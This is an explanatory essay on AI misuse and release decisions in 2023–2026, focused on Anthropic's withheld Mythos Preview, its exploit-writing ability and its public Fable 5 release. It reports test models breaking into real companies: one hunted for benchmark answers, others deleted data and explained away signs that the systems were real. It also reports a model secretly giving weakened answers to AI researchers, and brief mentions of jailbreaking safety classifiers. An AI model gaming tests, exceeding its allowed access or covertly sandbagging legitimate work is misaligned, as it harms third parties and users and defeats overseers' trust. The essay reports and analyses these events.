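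Open weights are part of the cause. As early as 2023, the charity reported that offenders were training Stable Diffusion further on pictures of specific children.

But some of the worst episodes involved gated services, where the developer could have prevented the harm. In January 2024 people used a free Microsoft tool built on OpenAI's image generator to make sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, and one post of them on the social network X got more than 45 million views before X removed it. Two years later X's own chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photos on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 Grok images that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised and did not check how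 many images showed real people without their consent.

OpenAI's ban on explicit videos seems to have worked better than this, although RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025) noted that Sora users shared prompts for getting round it. A developer that keeps control of a model can prevent much of this abuse if it tries. The warnings about sexual images were therefore right, and gated access helped, at least while people had no open model to use instead.

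Fake pictures of events have spread widely but done less measurable damage. In May 2023 a fake photo of an explosion near the Pentagon pushed US share prices down by about 0.3%, but they recovered within minutes once officials denied there had been an explosion.

The fear about elections came true, but in a different form from the one most people had imagined. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending on these ads was more than 3,000 times as high as in 2024 and that 90% of them came from Republican-affiliated groups. Campaigns spent the money on showing the ads, which would have cost about the same if they had used actors. The increase is so large mainly because campaigns had spent almost nothing on such ads before. The $187 million is less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast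 for all political advertising in the two years up to the midterms.

The most detailed count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks election advertising. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October the project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose this. In 2024 the project had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads.

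The true share of undisclosed ads is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project's researchers search for ads with an AI disclaimer, follow news reports, and look for signs of AI themselves (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), so they may miss a well-made ad without a disclaimer. No federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the many undisclosed ads.

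Some of these ads are not deceptive and use AI only in place of stock footage, such as two people shaking hands. Others fabricate an opponent's words. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. PolitiFact described six more ads, from a group called Citizens for Sanity, that feature a lifelike fake Talarico.

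OpenAI's safeguards were meant to stop people from faking public figures, but here a Senate candidate did it openly in a paid advertisement. A developer that restricts its own model can't do much about a practice that the law allows and other tools make easy. It is not clear whether the ads changed any votes. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that false claims may influence viewers even when they know an ad is AI-made, and that others may stop believing anything. Both effects are plausible, but researchers can't confirm either by counting ads.

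The developers were mostly right about how people would misuse these tools, but the delays did little to prepare anyone. The US made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent in May 2025, more than two and a half years after Stable Diffusion came out. The same law requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint, and it gave them until May 2026 to set up the removal process.

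## April and May 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview over its hacking ability

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that someone could misuse. For example, a shop's website might let customers see other people's invoices by changing the number at the end of the web address. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability, such as a short program that goes through the numbers and downloads every invoice. Writing an exploit can be much harder than spotting the vulnerability, because most important software has several layers of defence and an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get through them.

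A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so there is no patch for it. The name comes from the maker having had zero days to fix it. Finding zero-days and writing exploits for them used to take rare skill. Anthropic believed Claude Mythos Preview could do both better than almost any human.

### What Anthropic claimed

A draft Anthropic blog post leaked early through human error and a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In it, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

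Anthropic made its formal announcement on 7 April. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any computer running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

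Software makers had patched these examples, so outsiders could check them. But more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, according to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's security post. Anthropic could not describe those flaws without helping attackers. For many of them it published only a cryptographic hash, which would let it prove later what it had known, so at first outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust.

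Anthropic said the model had worked almost entirely without human steering. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security specialist with experience in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), quotes more of the company's post, in which Anthropic said its staff had given the model a program and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and attributed its skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If that is right, any developer that builds a better programming model will also get a better hacking model, even without intending to.

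Both Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could usually trigger a known software flaw, but only Mythos Preview could regularly turn one into a usable attack. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, cites a comparison in which Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Opus 4.6 managed two. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a smaller difference on CyberGym, a test in which a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The real gap was probably narrower, because the research organisation Epoch AI later used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had published with its next model.

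Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, explains that the skills that made Mythos Preview useful to defenders could also speed up attacks if everyone had it. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold this one. Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risks that the policy covers, such as help with biological weapons, to be low. It therefore withheld the model at its own discretion, and no rule determined when it should release the model. Anthropic said it would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output before releasing models of this class, and it planned to try these first on a less capable model.

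Anthropic made a much firmer claim about ability than OpenAI had made about GPT-2, and pointed to patched flaws as evidence. Its claim about harm was still vague. It wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", and mentioned attacks by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but did not estimate how many more attacks a release would cause. The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement and, as in 2019, came from the press. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that Anthropic had "billed" the model that way.

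### Who got access, and who got in anyway

Defenders who got the model through Project Glasswing could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source groups, whose volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies depend on.

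According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

Schneier and Lie worried about everyone outside the project. They expected Mythos Preview to work best on widely used software, which was common in its training data, and thought it sensible to let the makers of that software patch first. They expected the model to be less familiar with medical devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could supply the expertise the model lacked, while the people defending those systems had no access to the model. One reader of their essay replied that such software is usually so insecure that nobody needs Mythos to break into it. If so, withholding the model did little to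 help or harm hospitals and power stations.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the members had reportedly guessed where to find it. They had not used it for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group got the model before the US government's cyber-defence agency did, according to the headline of Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026).

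The group apparently did no harm. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But the public only learned of the incident two weeks later, because someone talked to a reporter. A foreign intelligence service that found the same way in would have kept quiet. The incident is a good reason to doubt that restricted access would keep out a determined attacker, though it doesn't show that any attacker had Mythos Preview.

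OpenAI had started its own trusted-access scheme for security work in February, and it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber within ten days of Anthropic's announcement. It limited this specialised version to vetted users but let anyone use the ordinary GPT-5.4, whereas Anthropic withheld a general-purpose model even from people who wanted it for writing or biology. OpenAI's arrangement lets far more people check their own software, but it depends on the public version refusing dangerous requests. The two schemes overlapped, since the security company Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, also used the later GPT-5.5-Cyber.

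### The British government's tests

The best early evidence from outside Anthropic came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises AISI ran, but each exercise tests a separate skill, and real attacks require many skills in sequence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore also reports a test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours.

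Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

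Both networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked common security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

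AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its results were still improving at that limit. In April, Willison (2026) relayed an inference by the writer Drew Breunig that if more spending always finds more flaws, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers spend on exploiting them. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing participants, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts, depending on how many of the tokens the model wrote itself. A human expert might charge about as much for 20 hours' work. The added danger would come more from availability than from low cost, because a criminal with access to the model would no longer need to find a willing expert and could run a hundred attempts at once.

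### What the makers of Firefox and curl found

AISI tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out attacks, while the maintainers of real software could judge whether the flaws it reported were genuine. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave the most detailed account in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

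According to Mozilla, open-source projects had known AI-written security reports mainly as "unwanted slop" a few months earlier. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, now wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Mozilla was a partner of Anthropic, but it is unlikely to have assigned so many people to work on flaws that weren't real.

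The figures are weaker evidence that attackers could have used the flaws. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity if it causes certain kinds of crash and generally doesn't check whether anyone could build an exploit from it. A single flaw is rarely enough to take over Firefox. Mozilla's records also show that the model repeatedly tried one way out of the browser's protected area and failed, because engineers had redesigned that part of Firefox after earlier attacks by people.

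The figures also don't show that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws. Opus 4.6 had found 22 in an earlier version of Firefox, according to heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI*. Between the two searches, Mozilla built a system that points a model at one file after another and makes it prove each flaw with a test, so the rise from 22 to 271 can't be attributed to the change of model alone. Mozilla credited both the better models and this system, which had already turned up an "impressive amount" with Opus 4.6.

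By contrast, Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer program built into many other products. The flaw was of low severity, and four other reports were false alarms. In his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said he saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than the AI tools that had already examined curl, and called the affair "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

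These results are more consistent than they seem. Curl is small, does few things, and is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. Earlier AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in it, leaving fewer for Mythos Preview to find. Stenberg conceded that those earlier flaws may have been easier to find. The result suggests that the earlier tools had caught almost everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have caught.

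Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked for a wider pattern in the public records of 21 organisations. The organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Epoch cautioned that discoveries might have jumped even with an older model, because Anthropic had just offered $100 million worth of searching for flaws and OpenAI was paying for some as well. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks, but it did not separate Anthropic's models from OpenAI's.

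### Repeating the findings with public models

Withholding Mythos Preview would have protected nobody if cheap public models could find the same flaws. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security checks, tested this within days of the announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that he gave eight small or cheap models the faulty piece of code from one of Anthropic's main examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small model worked it out completely and another came close, but a third reported that the code was sound.

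Critics of Anthropic, including Schneier and Gary Marcus, cited this test widely, often without mentioning its main limitation. Fort had shown the models the relevant code and explained what it was for, which made the task much easier than searching an entire codebase, as Anthropic said Mythos Preview had done. Fort acknowledged the limitation, but argued that a well-designed system around a cheap model could narrow down the search.

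A reader then suggested testing the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Most of them still reported a flaw. Of the six models Fort retested, only one was right in every run, and three were wrong every time. The models had identified the actual mistake in the original code, so they were not just guessing. But a tool that also flags sound code would overwhelm a volunteer maintainer with false reports.

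Two other companies tried larger public models. Vidoc Security gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a freely available tool for working through code. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 in none. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, told several models, including Opus 4.6, to look for vulnerabilities in the files containing the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that none of them found either flaw. Since Opus 4.6 got opposite results on the OpenBSD flaw in the two tests, the instructions and tools evidently matter a great deal. This supports Fort's argument about systems, though his company sells them.

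Fort replied that the essay's author had confused his "toy experiments" with AISLE's real product, which had matched or beaten Mythos Preview on well-checked programs and had found five flaws in curl, for instance. The author answered that the original article had drawn its conclusions from the toy experiments. Both have a point, although AISLE had also reached curl before Mythos Preview.

None of these tests required a public model to build a working exploit, which is where Mythos Preview seems to have been furthest ahead. Fort's models discussed how an attack might work, and he accepted that the most inventive step in Anthropic's example was beyond them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two new academic tests in which models must turn known, already patched flaws into attacks. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws from the engine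 that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of attack on 21 flaws, and the only other model to achieve it did so on two. On ExploitGym, which uses 898 flaws, with some defences switched off and two hours allowed per task, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran its own models, but university researchers built both tests, and those who built ExploitBench checked the results.

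This pattern supports Anthropic's case more than the sceptics allowed. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and they could already do much of that with public models. Because attackers need working exploits, withholding Mythos Preview mainly kept back the ability to build them, which attackers lacked.

### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the first publicly available rival to match Mythos Preview in an independent test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported on 1 May that GPT-5.5 had taken over AISI's simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10, the same as Mythos Preview's original result, though the difference between 2 and 3 hardly matters with so few attempts. By this measure, Mythos Preview's lead lasted at most 24 days, compared with six months for GPT-2.

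But GPT-5.5 had caught up with an early copy of Mythos Preview, the one AISI used in its first tests. According to Epoch AI, the Glasswing partners had received a stronger one on 7 April. In mid-May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer copy took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed, in 3 of 10. The difference between six successes and three on the company network could easily be luck, but the gap on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 achieved the most serious attack on at most two flaws, was too large to be luck.

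Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of which measured exploit writing, into a single index. The index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (range 1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview therefore still led every public rival at exploit writing when Epoch published its analysis on 11 June, 65 days after the announcement. Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available 6 to 12 months after 22 May.

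Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had been on sale for weeks without causing a disaster. This is only weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at the skill that worried Anthropic most. Attackers may also take longer than a few weeks to start using a new tool, and their victims can take longer still to notice.

The time for patching was short, whatever the exact lead. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. AISI could not tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend. Its longest tasks, at 12 hours, were already too easy to measure the newest models accurately.

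### Caution, marketing or a shortage of chips

Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, criticised Anthropic's motives in an interview that the podcast *Core Memory* published on 21 April. He told its host, Ashlee Vance, that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman granted that some of the safety concerns were real. But he said that for anyone who wanted such control, "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that". He compared Anthropic to someone who announces, "We have built a bomb. We were about to drop it on your head", and then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million to customers they choose.

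Altman's comparison is unfair about the money, because the $100 million was what Anthropic had promised to give away in free use. It is fairer about the choice of customers, and free use can be a good way to win paying customers. Altman was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was restricting its own security model at the time.

Schneier's view of Mythos was more mixed than the headlines about hype suggested. In a video he called it "marketing hype", relying mainly on AISLE's test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that he is apparently an adviser to AISLE. But in their essay, Schneier and Lie called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". They complained that Anthropic had shown only its successes. Security contractors had checked 198 of the model's severity ratings and agreed with 89% of them, but Anthropic had not said how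 many false alarms the model raised before those cases were selected. A model that finds a thousand real flaws along with a million false ones is a much smaller threat. Later reports gave a partial answer. The internet company Cloudflare found few false alarms, although four of the five reports to curl were wrong.

Some critics compared the warning to the one about GPT-2. One reader of Schneier and Lie's essay called it "pure marketing hype", just like OpenAI's "nearly identical claim" in 2019. Nobody seems to have counted how often people made this comparison, so it is hard to say how much GPT-2 shaped the reaction. The claims were not very similar, since Anthropic could point to real security holes in software that billions of people use. Not every independent observer was dismissive. Willison had thought even before the announcement that an "industry-wide reckoning" was coming and might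 justify a huge investment.

The third explanation is that Anthropic did not have enough computers. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report in which several people with knowledge of the matter said that the company was holding the model back until it had the capacity to serve customers. This is plausible, because a model that costs several times as much as its predecessor probably needs a lot of computing. But Anthropic could have rationed access by price or with a waiting list, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. A shortage also doesn't explain why it chose customers who maintain critical software, or why it wanted new safeguards before a wider release.

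Anthropic had both safety concerns and a shortage of chips as reasons to withhold the model in April, as OpenAI had when it held back Sora, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered more. If Anthropic could not have served the public anyway, it gave up little by withholding the model and deserves less credit for restraint than a company that turned away customers it could serve. The flaws in Firefox are real whether or not Anthropic was short of chips.

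Schneier and Lie objected to Anthropic alone choosing which infrastructure to defend first. They asked for independent audits, paid access for researchers outside the big companies, and compulsory publication of overall results, including failures. They did not ask Anthropic to release Mythos Preview to everyone.

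## June to November 2026: The public version of Mythos, and whether the cyber warning held up

On 9 June 2026, 63 days after refusing to release Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to everyone. It released Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users, both built on the same underlying model. Anthropic rated that model as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and it cost less than half as much to use.

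Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If they detect a request about hacking, or about most of biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting answers to train a rival model. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad, so they also catch harmless questions, but they affected fewer than 5% of sessions in early use. According to Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026), about 200 organisations already had Mythos Preview. They could move to Mythos 5, which has no such block on hacking requests.

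### An empty warning, or the plan carried out?

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out how quickly the company had changed course. In April it had considered no existing safeguard good enough, but by June it was selling a public version. The timing also invited suspicion because, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares on the stock market just over a week before the release. People will reasonably question whether a danger was real if it seems to disappear when the company needs customers.

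But Anthropic said in April that it would try out new safeguards on a less capable model first, and it appears to have done so. Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked hacking requests, but its successors, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, apparently had them. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

The facts fit this second reading better, because Fable 5 did not give the public the ability Anthropic had warned about. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks while the classifiers were on. Its release therefore can't show that open access to Mythos Preview would have been harmless.

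The launch also suggests that a shortage of chips was not the only reason for the April decision. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, and planned to charge subscribers extra after that until it had enough computing capacity. So it was probably still short of capacity in June, but released the model anyway.

The public model's safety now depended on its classifiers. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards on almost any request. They found none, but Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

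### Limits that users could not see

The first row over Fable 5 was about limits on its help with AI development, not about hacking. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it began with one paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. If users asked for help with the most advanced kinds of AI development, such as building systems to train large models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic.

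Researchers were furious within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Jeremy Howard, who in 2019 had liked the idea of withholding GPT-2 to gain some time, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

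Anthropic backed down the next day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it chose invisible limits because it could aim them more narrowly and launch sooner. Visible safeguards take longer, it said, because users can probe them for weaknesses and so they have to be robust. From then on, Anthropic would openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8. The restriction itself stayed, though Willison thought Anthropic should drop it.

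This bears on whether to believe Anthropic, though not on whether Mythos could hack. In April the company had asked outsiders to take its word for thousands of flaws that it couldn't describe. It has now offended AI researchers, who are among the best placed to judge such claims. Anthropic had at least disclosed the policy itself, though where few customers would look.

### Eighteen days of export controls

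On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both models, wherever they lived. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, reportedly because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

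According to the risk analysts at RANE (2026), the order reportedly came after Amazon gave the Trump administration a report describing a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. The White House worried that China might gain access to the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

The officials evidently believed the danger was real and did not trust Anthropic's safeguards to contain it. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

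While both models were offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that impressed people in Silicon Valley. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that the administration was still debating how to allow Anthropic's models back online. The day before, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

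On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls; Willison (2026) reproduces the notice. Customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

### Did Dario Amodei cry wolf twice?

That June, critics also brought up GPT-2 again online. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's research director in 2019, and they said he had now cried wolf twice.

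Amodei shares responsibility for the 2019 warning because he co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, but that text was heavily hedged. The critics were holding him to the Guardian's "too dangerous to release" headline. In the article itself, Amodei talked about how much bigger GPT-2 and its training data were than their predecessors, while Jack Clark discussed misuse.

The second half of the charge was premature in any case, because in June the public could use Fable 5 to write software, but Anthropic still restricted the hacking ability it had warned about.

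### Models that broke into real companies

In July it emerged that AI models had broken into real companies with no criminal involved. On 11 July, models that OpenAI was testing got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and reached the database that held them. ExploitGym was one of the two tests on which Mythos Preview had done so well in May. Hugging Face shut the models out after two days and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

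OpenAI confirmed five days later that the intruders were its own models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models had also reached the systems of at least two other outside parties.

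Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it disclosed a fourth in September. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

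In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment, judging that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad.

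Other developers had similar incidents. In August CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three. AISI also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose.

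These incidents do not confirm Anthropic's April warning that people would use such a model to attack others, because the testers meant no harm and the models went beyond the exercise. The incidents do add to the evidence about ability, since the victims were real companies and not simulated networks. But Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also got in, and Opus 4.6 was far worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits. Some of the targets must have been fairly weak, so the incidents are weak evidence of what the stronger models added.

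### Thickstun's case for scepticism

John Thickstun, an AI researcher, argued in a 2026 Guardian article, *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, that OpenAI had been running the same media campaign since GPT-2. He said that investors take the company's warnings about the dangers of AI as evidence of how powerful it is, and noted that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after the GPT-2 announcement. He also thought OpenAI wanted regulators to treat it as one of the few companies that can be trusted with powerful AI.

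Thickstun called the break-in remarkable evidence of skill, but he objected to what OpenAI wanted people to conclude from it. The order of events counts somewhat against him, since Hugging Face had gone public and reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. A company planning a publicity campaign would be unlikely to start that way, though it could still try to make the best of an embarrassing event. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted by The National (2026), said that if he had committed a felony, lawyers, "not my marketing team", would have written his press release.

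The Microsoft investment is also weak evidence, because it followed both the warning and OpenAI's demonstration of the most fluent text generator anyone had seen.

Other outsiders took the incident more seriously, and it lowered their opinion of OpenAI. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American he was surprised that the company had not already been monitoring its agents' whole sequences of actions.

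Thickstun had a stronger argument about access. He expected computer systems to become safer if attackers and defenders have equally good AI. Hugging Face had wanted AI to help it analyse the attack, but the leading American models' safeguards got in the way, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. Fortune (2026) later established that the American models Hugging Face had tried were Anthropic's. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

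One drawback of gated access is that a filter can't easily distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Wider trusted access would have solved Hugging Face's problem without also helping attackers. Events that autumn showed that equal access doesn't give attackers and defenders equal speed.

### Flaws, fixes and attacks since April

Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports that the number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. By one recount, 17,049 were published in October alone, nearly four times as many as in October 2025.

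Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, attributes most of the increase to people using AI to find them. That is very plausible, but the public records don't show who or what found each flaw. The danger is also smaller than the total suggests, because the number of flaws that need urgent patching, those that attackers already use or probably soon will, has not grown much.

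Totals for repairs are harder to find than totals for discoveries, but Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance as saying that teams don't always have time to test each update fully before installing it.

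Attackers are also getting faster. According to VulnCheck, the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about halfway through those six months, so the model can't explain the whole change. Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, put the average much lower, at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin before a fix exists.

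Criminals and spies were using AI before Mythos Preview existed. Smith (2025) reported in November 2025 that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Like OpenAI's earlier reports on propaganda, these accounts cover only what a company catches on its own service.

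Nobody seems to have a reliable count of attacks that depended on AI. Making one would be hard because a victim may learn which flaw an intruder used without learning who or what wrote the exploit.

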